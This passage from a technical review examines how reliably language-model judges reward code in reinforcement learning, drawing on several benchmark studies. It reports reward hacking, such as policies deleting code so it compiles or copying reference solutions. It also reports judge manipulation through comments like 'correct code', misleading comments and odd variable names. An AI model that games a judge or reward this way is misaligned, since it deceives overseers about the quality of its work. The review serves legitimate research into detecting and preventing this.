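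The half-rewarded patch becomes more likely, though by much less than the correct ones. With rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, this happens whenever the group contains more zeros than ones. Once the policy earns more ones than zeros, the same patch gets a negative advantage. A fixed half reward therefore encourages code that compiles early in training and later discourages code that compiles but is wrong.

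The risk is greatest on problems that the policy can't yet solve. If one attempt earns 0.5 and the other seven earn 0, the first gets an advantage of +2.65. A correct patch in its place would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. *Kevin* (2025) describes this effect in training on GPU programs, where the reward didn't come from a judge. A small model often copied the reference implementation instead of writing its own program. On problems too hard for it, the copies were probably the only answers with a positive reward, so normalisation reinforced them disproportionately. The remedies were a stronger starting model and a stricter check that gave copies no reward.

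The product avoids the problem by giving no reward for compiling alone. But it often leaves a group with no reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from. When Li and colleagues removed the half reward, the agent became worse at managing its long sequences of tool calls and at stopping when it should. When they rewarded compiling alone, the compile rate rose sharply and then fell back, and correctness did not improve. Their full method raised the share of repairs that both compiled and had the right meaning from 38.5% to 53.5%, although it included other changes besides the layered reward. With the half reward in place, about 30% of attempts still scored 0.5, so wrong repairs that compile remained common.

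### CCrepairBench puts the judge first

Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) reverse the order in *CCrepairBench*. Their task is also to repair code that doesn't compile, in this case single C++ programs. They collected error types from Microsoft's documentation and used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to write programs that trigger each one. The same model then compared the actual compiler output with the intended error, and they kept a program only if the two matched.

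A large prompted judge reads the broken program, the compiler's error message and the proposed repair. It has no reference solution, so it is a reference-free judge, although the broken original does show roughly what the program was meant to do. It puts each repair into one of four classes:

- A "Genuine Fix" resolves the error and keeps the original logic.
- A "Trivial Deletion" gets rid of the error by removing the code that caused it.
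- An "Excessive Modification" changes more than the error requires.
- An "Invalid Fix" leaves the error in place or adds new ones.

Only a "Genuine Fix" verdict opens the gate:

$$R = S_{\text{judge}} + S_{\text{compile}}$$

S_judge is 0.5 for a "Genuine Fix" and 0 for anything else. S_compile adds another 0.5 if the code compiles and S_judge is above zero. A deletion that compiles therefore scores 0, as long as the judge recognises it as a deletion.

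Because the judge runs before the compiler, the half reward goes almost entirely to programs the judge has mislabeled. A genuine fix must by definition resolve the compile error, so if the judge labels a repair "Genuine Fix" and the code then fails to compile, the label is almost certainly wrong, yet the policy keeps 0.5. Checking compilation first and then requiring a "Genuine Fix" verdict would deny reward to both deletions and broken code. It would also have avoided over a third of the judge calls at the start of training, when 36.1% of repairs didn't compile.

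Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, sampling eight repairs for each broken program. They varied how much of the maximum total reward of 1 a repair earned for a "Genuine Fix" verdict. The figures are percentages of repairs.

| Training of the 1.5B model | Judged genuine | Compiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 63.9 |
| Supervised, on about 14,000 repairs by Qwen3-32B | 62.1 | 75.2 |
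| Reinforcement learning, judge reward 0 | 0.9 | 97.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, judge reward 0.1 | 27.6 | 33.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, judge reward 0.5 | 70.8 | 81.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, judge reward 0.9 | 69.4 | 81.1 |

Without the judge's reward, the policy learned to delete code. Nearly every repair compiled, but 96% of the successful compilations came from trivial deletion. The printed formula gives the compile bonus only when S_judge is positive, so it would never give any reward if the judge's reward were zero. This run must have dropped that condition and rewarded compiling alone.

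If a line calls a function that the program never declares, a real repair requires working out what the function should do, but deleting the line removes the error without any understanding of the program. Deletion works on most other compile errors too. RLCF's compile-only ablation gave weaker evidence of a similar problem. CodeGen's compiling programs only became less likely to be correct in that ablation, whereas here the policy almost entirely stopped doing the task. Deletion is probably easier to discover when the task is repair, because the compiler's message often identifies the line to delete.

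Deletion is also easy to spot, even for a judge that isn't very accurate. The ablation shows that a judge can stop a policy from removing large amounts of code. It is weak evidence that the judge would notice a repair that compiles but subtly changes the program's behaviour.

Training with the full reward raised the share of the 1.5B model's outputs judged genuine from 49.9% to 70.8%, and the share that compiled from 63.9% to 81.9%. It then performed about as well as a 14B model without this training, which scored 71.1% and 78.3%. A 0.5B model trained the same way rose from 32.8% to 58.2% judged genuine and from 52.9% to 72.8% compiling.

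The compile rates are reliable because a compiler measured them, but the rates of genuine fixes are less reliable because the same judge gave the reward and measured the result. The measured rate of genuine fixes would also have risen if the policy had learned to write repairs that this judge tends to overrate.

Sun and colleagues compared the judge with five experts, who classified 100 repairs. The experts' most common verdict on each repair became the reference answer. For each of the four classes, an F1 score combines how often a verdict of that class is right with what share of its true members the judge finds. Macro F1 is the average of these four scores. The judge's macro F1 was 0.602, and the experts scored 0.592 against one another. Sun and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable.

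That conclusion has several problems. A difference of 0.01 on 100 cases is too small to mean anything. Sun and colleagues also scored the judge against the experts' consensus, but scored each expert against the other individuals. This favours the judge, because a consensus partly cancels out the odd opinions of single experts and so is easier to match. And if experts agree this poorly, the four classes are probably hard to apply, so matching the experts' score is weak evidence that the judge is reliable. F1 also doesn't show how often the judge calls a deletion genuine, which is the error that matters most because it rewards the policy for the deletion. Confusing a deletion with an invalid fix lowers F1 too, but leaves the reward at zero. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the judge called deletions genuine.

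The run with a judge reward of 0.1 made the model much worse than it was before training, and Sun and colleagues don't explain why. If the gate was in place, a genuine fix that compiled still earned the most and a deletion still earned nothing, so the policy should have improved much as it did with 0.5. If the gate was missing, deletions would have earned 0.9 and the compile rate should have risen sharply, as it did with a judge reward of zero, but it fell to 33.5%. The run may have collapsed, which would mean the method is less stable than the other rows suggest.

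Tests written by other people give a check that doesn't depend on the judge. On HumanEval, reinforcement learning raised the 1.5B model's score from 54.9% to 56.9%, while supervised training raised it to 57.1%. On HumanEval+, which adds more tests, supervised training led by 53.4% to 51.6%. Reinforcement learning was slightly ahead on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and on its extended version. Its 56.3% on the extended version was still just below the untrained model's 56.6%. Sun and colleagues write that reinforcement learning consistently beat supervised training on these benchmarks, but their own table shows it behind on HumanEval and HumanEval+.

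The 0.5B model seems to have gained far more, going from 40.2% to 56.7% on HumanEval. It gained 16.4 or 16.5 points on each of the four benchmarks, which left it almost level with a model three times its size. Such uniform gains are strange for training on C++ repairs, and the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### When nearly every score is perfect

CCrepairBench's judge gives a verdict, which is either right or wrong. A judge that gives scores can also fail by giving almost everything full marks. Researchers call this saturation, and GRPO makes its effects worse.

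Suppose that eight programs are equally good, and a judge gives seven of them 1.0 and the eighth 0.9 by a slip. The mean is 0.9875 and the standard deviation is about 0.033. The advantage of the eighth program is

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.9875}{0.033} \approx -2.65$$

and each of the others gets about +0.38. A score of 0 instead of 0.9 would have led to the same advantages, because the division removes the size of the gap. In the earlier group with two correct patches, the complete failures got only −0.73. A good program that loses a tenth of a point by accident can thus get more than three times the negative advantage of a program that failed outright. If the judge makes no slip at all, the group teaches the policy nothing.

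Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, ran into a saturated judge. In their method, TraceLift, the policy writes a plan in words, and a second model with fixed weights, the executor, turns the plan into code. The judge scores the plan and never sees the code. Tests then check the code, and the reward is

$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,s\,u$$

V is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The judge's score for the plan, s, is between 0 and 1. The uplift, u, is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without one, each estimated from three attempts.

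Suppose the executor succeeds once in three attempts without a plan and every time with one, so that u is 2/3. If the code passes, a plan with a score of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.8, and one with a score of 0.3 earns 0.6. A high score adds nothing if the plan doesn't change the success rate. If the plan makes the executor worse, u is negative and a higher score lowers the reward further. A plan that raises the success rate from zero to one in three can still earn up to 0.17 when the program that V measures fails.

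TraceLift's usual judge is a trained reward model. For comparison, Han and colleagues replaced it with a prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had written scoring instructions but no extra training. Out of 600 logged scores, 573 were exactly 1.0, and the average was 0.990. They show mathematically why such a judge is useless here. If s has the same value c for every plan, the expected reward is

$$0.5(1+c)\,q - 0.5\,c\,q_0$$

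where q is the executor's chance of success with the plan and q₀ is its chance without one. On any given problem c and q₀ are the same for all plans, so the reward ranks the plans exactly as the tests alone would.

The usual reward model was trained to detect small flaws in reasoning. Han and colleagues took 3,000 programming problems and 3,000 school mathematics problems, each with a good line of reasoning, and removed the final code or answer. A language model then made several damaged copies of each line of reasoning by changing a small part. For programming, the seven kinds of damage included a missing edge case, an off-by-one error, an unsuitable algorithm and a plan too slow for the input. Another prompted model rated every version on five scales, such as whether it showed a correct understanding of the task and whether its steps fitted together.

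In each training update, the reward model scored an original piece of reasoning and four damaged copies of it. It learned to predict the ratings on the five scales and the overall rating. It was also trained with the usual pairwise loss for reward models, with the original as the better answer and a damaged copy as the worse one. This pairwise training is close to the model's task in GRPO, which is to rank several answers to one problem. During the policy's training, the reward model received only the problem and the plan, so it too worked as a reference-free judge.

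The reward model scored the original above a damaged copy in 99.15% of pairs from 299 groups kept out of its training. Originals averaged 0.933 and damaged copies 0.273. But these groups were all mathematical, and the same procedure had produced their errors, so the figures don't show how well the model would detect natural mistakes in programming plans. The results of training are stronger evidence. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when Qwen2.5-7B served as both planner and executor. The last column covers all the problems in HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems.

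| Reward for the planner | HumanEval | All four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.90 | 50.49 |
| Tests only | 70.12 | 52.28 |
| Tests + prompted judge's score × uplift | 67.07 | 51.54 |
| Tests + reward model's score | 65.85 | 51.55 |
| Tests + reward model's score × uplift | 72.56 | 54.89 |

With the saturated judge, the policy's HumanEval score fell from 68.90% to 67.07%, a drop of three problems out of 164, while its scores on the other three benchmarks rose. Training with the reward model also ended at 67.07% on HumanEval when Han and colleagues estimated the uplift from five attempts instead of three, so the drop may well be noise. The overall averages are more informative. With one, three or five attempts, the reward model's average stayed between 53.18% and 54.89%, above both tests alone and the prompted judge. The prompted judge averaged only 0.7 points below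 tests alone, which would fit occasional mistakes by the judge misdirecting the training.

The last two rows of the table compare adding the reward model's score to the test result with multiplying it by the uplift. With the sum, a plan could earn up to 0.5 even if the code failed, and the policy did no better than with tests alone. The product gained 3.3 points. This gain seems to depend on both the uplift, which uses extra test runs, and a score that can distinguish between plans. The prompted judge's reward contained the same uplift, but its score was so nearly constant that it hardly mattered, and that policy did no better than the one trained on the sum.

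Another approach is to keep the fine-grained scores out of GRPO's comparison. Li and colleagues, working on build failures, rank whole attempts by rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and use a judge's scores for individual steps only to divide the update within an attempt. In a successful attempt, each step's weight is its score divided by the attempt's average. If nine steps of equal length score 1.0 and a tenth scores 0.9 by mistake, the tenth step's weight falls by about 9%, and the attempt's rank doesn't change. A judge that gave every step the top score would do no harm, because every weight would stay at 1. In runs that started from the same partly trained model, adding these step scores raised accuracy from 48% to 53% and cut the average number of steps from 23.5 to 17.0.

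## How often is a judge right about code it has not run, and what misleads it?

Researchers can test a judge before any policy trains against it. They give it a fixed set of programs, run the programs to see which are correct, and count how often the judge's verdicts match the results. The people and models that wrote the programs weren't optimizing for this judge's approval, so the tests measure its accuracy under fairly easy conditions. The judges in this section are prompted and reference-free unless the text says otherwise.

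### One program, one verdict

In *CodeJudge-Eval*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) had 16 language models write Python solutions to 457 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and competition problems. They ran every solution, and kept only problems with many tests so that few wrong solutions would pass by luck. Twelve models then classified 1,860 of the solutions without running them. The easiest version of the task had three classes: correct, doesn't compile, and any other error.

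GPT-4o chose the right class for 84.3% of the solutions, but a judge that always answered "other error" would have scored 81.2%. Macro F1, which CCrepairBench also used, is a better guide because it gives the rarer classes equal weight. By that measure, always answering "other error" scored 29.9, GPT-4o scored 38.2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the twelve, scored 50.8. Most of the small open models did worse than random guessing. One of them, Mistral-Nemo, classified 9.6% of the solutions correctly, the same as a judge that accepted every solution.

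A model that could solve a problem itself often misjudged other models' solutions to it. Problems that were easier to solve weren't reliably easier to judge.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports enough to calculate a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, which neither accuracy nor F1 gives by itself. For each of five programming languages, it uses 200 problems from beginners' contests, each with one correct and one wrong solution written by people. The wrong solutions all gave wrong answers, rather than just failing to compile or running out of time. In C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, GPT-4o judged 84% to 90% of the correct solutions to be correct, but also 37% to 43% of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash was somewhat stricter, at 77% to 83% and 29% to 39%.

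Those false-positive rates are high. In the earlier example, Codex wrote 1,000 programs for the odd-number problem, and 170 were correct. With GPT-4o's rates for Python, the judge would accept 144 of the correct programs and 306 of the 830 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the programs it accepted would be wrong.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, built their test set by damaging good programs. Language models applied one or more of 45 written rules, such as "introduce an off-by-one error" or "remove the base case of a recursion", and the researchers ran tests to check whether each result still worked. In one example, the original program strips everything but digits from a phone number. The damaged version converts the text to a number first, so it fails on input that the original handled. The final set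 has 1,962 programs in C++, Java and Python, each with a score from 0 to 5. A score of 3 or more means the program works, and the higher scores depend on how clean the code is.

A simple judge using DeepSeek-V3.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash separated working programs from broken ones with a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.35 to 0.40. MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. If half the programs work, an MCC of 0.4 could describe a judge that accepts 70% of working programs and 30% of broken ones, or a stricter judge that accepts 50% and 13%. The stricter judge is probably the closer match, since both models scored programs too low on average. Excluding programs written for a different problem, the true average score was 2.94, while DeepSeek's average was 2.36 and Gemini's was 1.81.

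Moon and colleagues found judges that accept too much code, while Wang and colleagues found judges that score code too low. Wang and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful encourages them to flag defects, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-4o accepted so many wrong programs. The two studies used different models, questions and code, and any of these differences could explain the opposite results. A developer who wants to know which way a judge errs has to test it on programs like those the policy writes.

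### Choosing the better of two programs

A judge can also compare two answers and pick one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. Strong models wrote the answers to LiveCodeBench problems that first appeared between May 2023 and April 2025, and LiveCodeBench's tests determined which answers were correct. The judge picks between two programs in the code generation task, two repairs of a broken program in the code repair task, and two predictions of what a correct program should output in the test generation task.

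Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges, showing each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for seven of the judges. Guessing would score 50. "Thinking" models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

| Judge | Kind | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted, thinking | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Prompted, thinking | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
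| QwQ-32B | Prompted, thinking | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted, thinking | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |
| Self-Taught-70B | Trained to judge | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Reward model | 57.8 | 51.5 | 56.6 |

The best judges in the table do far better than guessing, but they still choose the wrong program in about one of every five pairs. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The 21-point gap in code generation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet suggests judging improves quickly between model generations, so current models may well do better than any of these.

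These scores look higher than those for single verdicts, but the two kinds can be put on the same scale. Suppose a judge gives each program in a pair a separate verdict, and a coin toss decides whenever the verdicts agree. If T is its true-positive rate and F its false-positive rate, the chance of choosing the correct program is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{T - F}{2}$$

GPT-4o's rates for Python in the experiment by Moon and colleagues imply that it would choose correctly about 74% of the time. To match Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82% on code generation, a judge would need a gap of 64 points between its two rates, such as 82% and 18%. The hypothetical judge from the first section of this report, with rates of 90% and 10%, would choose correctly 90% of the time, which no judge in *CodeJudgeBench* achieved.

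Training R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter thinking model, to solve problems helped it judge code more than training it specifically to judge did. The original model averaged 64.7% over the three tasks. RM-R1-14B, a version with extra training as a judge, averaged 63.1%. DeepCoder-14B, which had extra training in writing code, averaged 66.0%, and AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and then programming problems, averaged 73.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the data for training judges contains too little code and too much about general human preferences.

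### Coarse verdicts and fine scores

Jiang and colleagues had judges score programs from 1 to 5 on about 1,000 of the code-generation pairs. Each judge scored the two programs in a pair separately, and the one with the higher score won. Most judges gave both programs the same score in about half of the pairs. QwQ-32B, for instance, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7%, and tied the rest.

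They conclude that comparing two programs directly works much better than scoring each one separately, but part of the difference comes from how they count ties. If a coin toss had settled every tie, the four Qwen judges they tested (the three Qwen3 models and QwQ) would have been right in 64% to 69% of pairs when scoring separately. The same judges were right in 71% to 76% of pairs when they saw both programs together, so comparison is still better, by 5 to 11 points. When QwQ gave the two programs different scores, it favoured the correct one about 86% of the time.

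Judges in *CodeJudge-Eval* also scored lower when they had to choose among more classes. Zhao, Luo and colleagues added tasks with six and nine classes, in which the judge had to name the kind of error, such as a crash, a wrong answer or a program that takes too long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's macro F1 fell from 50.8 with three classes to 27.0 with six and 19.1 with nine. Most of that fall reflects the lower score expected from random guessing, which dropped from 25.7 to 15.1 and then 10.8. Claude scored about twice as well as guessing with three classes and about 1.8 times as well with nine. GPT-4o's advantage over guessing shrank more, from about 1.5 times to 1.3.

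For reinforcement learning, the order of the scores often matters more than their level. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so scoring them all a point too low does no harm. Wang and colleagues found that judges ranked programs more accurately than they scored them. On programs with true scores from 1 to 5, a simple judge's ranking had a correlation of about 0.40 with the true ranking. Agreement on the scores themselves was 0.32 for DeepSeek and 0.20 for Gemini, where 1 means identical scores. They advise against using a score threshold to accept code unless the judge has been calibrated. However, their correlations pool programs from many problems, while GRPO depends on the order of answers to a single problem.

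The judges did worse on properties that were harder to check. Most of them easily recognised programs that belonged to a different problem, with an MCC above 0.75. The MCC fell to between 0.05 and 0.15 when they had to separate clean programs from working but untidy ones. Simple measures of similarity to the reference did better there, at 0.25 to 0.33. That advantage may partly come from how Wang and colleagues built the set, which seems to include the reference programs themselves, and these match perfectly and have top scores for quality. Even so, the judges' low MCC is discouraging for anyone who plans to use tests for correctness and a prompted judge for style.

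### Does longer reasoning help?

In *CodeJudgeBench* the thinking models beat the others by a wide margin. Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, scored higher on code generation than judges with 70 billion parameters. But the thinking models are also newer and were trained differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of their lead comes from the reasoning itself. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lead to the models' habit of checking their own work, which is plausible because judging code is also a form of checking.

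A cleaner comparison would use one model and vary how much it can reason. Zhao, Luo and colleagues came close by adding a worked example to the judge's prompt, either with step-by-step reasoning or with the answer alone. Including the reasoning helped the judge identify the kind of error, but sometimes lowered the judge's score when it only had to choose among the three broad classes.

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a closely related skill, predicting what a program will output. Restructuring the programs and adding misleading text lowered the performance of 17 models by 23.2% on average, or by 13.8% when they reasoned step by step. Even with reasoning, the models still used false descriptions as a shortcut and sometimes reasoned their way into agreeing with them.

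Wang and colleagues also tried a judge called CodeVisionary, which plans its own investigation, uses tools and then holds a discussion among several copies of the model. Its MCC for telling working programs from broken ones was 17% higher than the simple judge's with DeepSeek and 21% higher with Gemini. Much of this gain probably comes from the tools, which let the judge run the code, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning alone.

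CodeVisionary, the more elaborate judge, was also less consistent. Wang and colleagues scored the same programs five times with Gemini. Agreement between the five runs was 0.87 for the simple judge and 0.52 for CodeVisionary, where 1 would mean identical scores. Each planning step adds some randomness. This averages out over a whole benchmark, but in training each program usually gets only one score, so the policy learns from the random error in that score.

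### What a reference adds

A judge that is given reference code no longer has to work out what the program should do. *CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) compares several judging methods with and without reference code, and the methods based on language models consistently did better with it. In *CodeJudge*'s own method, the model looks for faults before it gives a score. With a reference, its scores had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the true results. Without one, it still beat most of the competing methods that had a reference. Prompting the judge well may therefore help about as much as giving it a reference solution.

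The judge can also write its own reference. *CodeJudgeBench*'s standard prompt has general-purpose judges solve the problem first and then compare the two answers with their solution. This works only if the judge's solution is right and the judge makes the comparison correctly. Zhao, Luo and colleagues found that models often misjudge solutions to problems they can solve.

Errors in the reference can also mislead a judge that compares programs against it. Suppose the reference for the odd-number problem had the remainder bug and skipped negative odd numbers. The more carefully a judge compared programs, the more reliably it would reject the correct loop, which gives a different result for a list such as [−3], and accept a policy's program with the same bug.

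Even a correct reference can mislead the judge when the policy's program uses a different algorithm. The judge must then decide whether two dissimilar programs always give the same result. If that is too hard, it may rely on how similar they look, which is a poor guide. Wang and colleagues tested three measures of similarity to the reference and found that, excluding programs for other problems, their rank correlations with the true scores were between 0.11 and 0.15.

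A reference doesn't stop a judge from missing obvious faults either. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) gave a prompted Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct the reference for each problem, and it still accepted 60.6% of one trained model's answers that Python couldn't parse. Nearly all of these answers had a mismatched bracket. A compile check catches this kind of error with almost no compute, so it is worth keeping even when the judge seems strong.

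### Agreement with human raters

Many studies of judges measure agreement with people. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) reviews several of these studies in software engineering and reports that some judges' scores correlate fairly highly with human scores, though results vary by task. In one of these studies, Crupi and colleagues found that large proprietary models such as GPT-4-turbo were the most reliable judges, while smaller models often accepted incorrect code.

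For correctness, though, ratings from people who only read the code are a weak standard. *CodeJudge* notes that many developers would also struggle to assess code without running and debugging it. The experts who classified repairs in CCrepairBench agreed with one another only moderately. A judge that matches such raters may make the same mistakes they do.

Wang and colleagues report much better agreement. Two experts independently scored 196 programs, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.967. But the experts could see how each program differed from the good version, which rule had produced the change and which tests failed, so they didn't have to find any bugs. They only had to decide how clean the code was and how large a repair it needed. Their agreement shows that the scale is clear, but it is little evidence of how well people judge code by reading it.

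### Order and length

The order of the programs matters only when the judge sees two at once. In *CodeJudgeBench*, some judges' accuracy changed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct program came first or second. With a 14-point gap, the judge must have picked the same position in both orders for at least 14% of the pairs, regardless of which program was there.

The preferred position differs between judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B tended to choose the second answer in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better in code generation when the correct answer came first, but did better in code repair when it came second. Position affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least. Outside code, *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a general preference for the first answer, so a correction that works for chat may make a code judge worse. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the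 results removes the preference but requires a second call to the judge.

KC also describes a general preference for longer answers, regardless of quality. Length affects code judges too, but not always in the same direction. Moon and colleagues added a function that the program never calls, which made the average Python program over 60% longer without changing what it does. GPT-4o then accepted fewer programs, both correct and wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient, and its false-positive rate rose from 36.5% to 43.2%. In a further experiment with more padding, the extra code could lead a judge to accept wrong programs.

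The wording of the judge's prompt can matter as much. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard kept pairs of programs the same and added one cue at a time to the prompt, such as a claim of authority that favoured one program. The cues raised accuracy when they pointed to the correct program and lowered it, sometimes a lot, when they pointed to the wrong one. The largest drop for a GPT-based judge was from 77.5% to 62.5%, when a distraction was added in the test-generation task.

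They also found that one general-purpose Qwen judge answered in the required format only about 44% of the time, and often kept writing until it reached its output limit. A small Qwen model specialised for code used the required format about 99% of the time. In training, someone has to decide what reward a program gets when the judge doesn't return a usable verdict, and with the general-purpose judge that decision would affect more than half of the programs.

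### Comments and names

The policy controls the comments and variable names in its code. Moon and colleagues removed all comments from their programs and then made changes one at a time, none of which affected what a program does. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong Python programs that each judge accepted.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, wrong | Gemini 2.0 Flash, correct | Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrong |
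|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 79.7 | 36.5 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 88.1 | 48.2 |
| Comment: an expert wrote this | 84.6 | 39.2 | 81.3 | 39.8 |
| Comment: a beginner wrote this | 79.6 | 29.0 | 76.0 | 32.2 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5 | 17.5 | 68.8 | 23.5 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3 | 44.6 | 84.3 | 48.2 |

The words "correct code" raised both judges' false-positive rates by about 12 points. GPT-4o's rate also rose by 9 to 12 points in C++, Java and JavaScript, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. The claim that an expert wrote the program had an effect of only two or three points in Python, which may be noise in a sample of 200 wrong programs. Comments that misdescribed the task increased rejections of correct programs the most. GPT-4o rejected 15.3% of correct Python programs without these comments and 39.5% with them.

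Meaningless variable names made both judges more willing to accept wrong programs. The effect began with names of two letters and grew as the names became longer. Moon and colleagues suggest that a judge may take unusual names as a sign of sophistication. Meaningless names also make code harder to follow, so the judges may also have found fewer of the mistakes.

The comments mostly changed how often the judges accepted a program, and had less effect on their ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. GPT-4o's true-positive rate was 48 points above its false-positive rate without any comment, and 43 points above it with either "correct code" or the misleading descriptions. If every program in a GRPO group had the same comment, the judge could therefore rank them almost as well as before. But if only some of them had it, a wrong program with the comment might beat a correct one without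 it, and training could then teach the policy to add the comment every time.

Moon and colleagues asked the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict, but the biases remained. Their judges were all non-thinking models from early 2025 or before. Thinking models also seem to be affected. The later conference version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds and reports that all of them were sensitive to variable names and misleading comments. Outside code, *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool for testing judges on subjects such as safety and persuasion, found none that was reliable in every setting, and changes in formatting or wording sometimes caused failures.

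One simple defence against misleading comments is to delete all comments before the judge sees the code. Jiang and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy, averaged over 12 judges, from 70.3% to 69.3%. They call the decline significant and recommend giving the judge the policy's entire response, including any explanation around the code, which raised accuracy to 71.4%. That advice makes sense for ranking answers from models that have never trained against the judge. In reinforcement learning, however, removing such an easy way to influence the verdict seems worth the loss of one or two points. Deleting comments leaves variable names unchanged, but a program could rename those automatically.

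### Who wrote the code

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the programs. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in *CodeJudgeBench*'s code-generation task, where the same model wrote both programs in a pair.

| Judge | Code by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Code by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 judges | 62.1 | 69.3 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9 | 82.8 | 90.5 |
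| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.1 | 69.7 | 86.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.3 | 66.2 | 73.4 |

The average judge was 17 points less accurate on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs than on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The two models' programs were also for different sets of problems, because Jiang and colleagues could use only problems that the model writing the programs sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A stronger model fails mainly on harder problems, and its mistakes are probably subtler. If so, a judge that does well on the starting policy's programs may become less accurate as the policy improves, even if the policy never learns to exploit the judge.

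The model that wrote the programs made a bigger difference when the judge had more programs to choose from. Jiang and colleagues took five programs per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs but in only 42% with its own.

A judge might go easy on code like its own, which would matter a great deal in training, where the judge and the policy often belong to the same family of models. Fetanat cites *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) as evidence that judges can favour answers that look familiar. *CodeJudgeBench* can't test this bias directly, because its judges never choose between their own program and another model's. As a rougher check, the table can show whether a judge is unusually bad at spotting its own mistakes.

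Compared with the average judge, all three models in the table did worst on their own code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 6 points below average on its own programs, but only 1 and 3 points below on the Gemini models' programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was level with the average on its own programs and 1 and 7 points above it on the other models' programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 10.7 points above average on its own programs and 11.0 and 13.5 points above on the others. Several of these differences are smaller than the likely error, since each column covers only a few hundred pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's pattern changes when the judges see code without comments. The results are a hint that models overlook their own kind of mistake. Until someone tests this properly, that is a reason to choose a judge from a different model family than the policy.

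## How much judge error can training tolerate?

If the policy usually writes wrong code, a judge with error rates like those that Moon and colleagues measured for GPT-4o will give most of its rewards to wrong programs. Training can still improve the policy, because improvement depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct programs than wrong ones. But this holds only if the judge's mistakes are random, since the policy can learn a pattern in them instead of the task.

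### Errors at fixed rates

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to programs it accepts and 0 to programs it rejects. T is its true-positive rate and F its false-positive rate. Suppose also that every correct program has the same chance T of being accepted, and every wrong program the same chance F, whatever the code looks like. If c is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

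$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid y] = F + (T-F)\,c(y)$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive this for automatic checkers of mathematics answers, but it applies to any judge that meets the assumption. The policy gradient weights each program's gradient term by its reward, so the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = F\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] + (T-F)\,\mathbb{E}[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$$

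The first term is zero because the probabilities of all possible programs add up to 1, so a constant reward can't make them all more likely. The second term is the update that a perfect judge would give, multiplied by T − F. If T is greater than F, the judge's errors therefore shrink the average update without changing its direction. If T equals F, the average update is zero, and if T is less than F, it reverses direction.

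Suppose a policy writes 100 programs, of which 20 are correct, and the judge has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3. The judge accepts 18 correct programs and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the programs it rewards are wrong. That is lower than the 80% of all the programs that were wrong, because a correct program is three times as likely to be rewarded. The average update still moves the policy toward correct code, but it is 60% as large as with a perfect judge.

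### The effect of GRPO's normalisation

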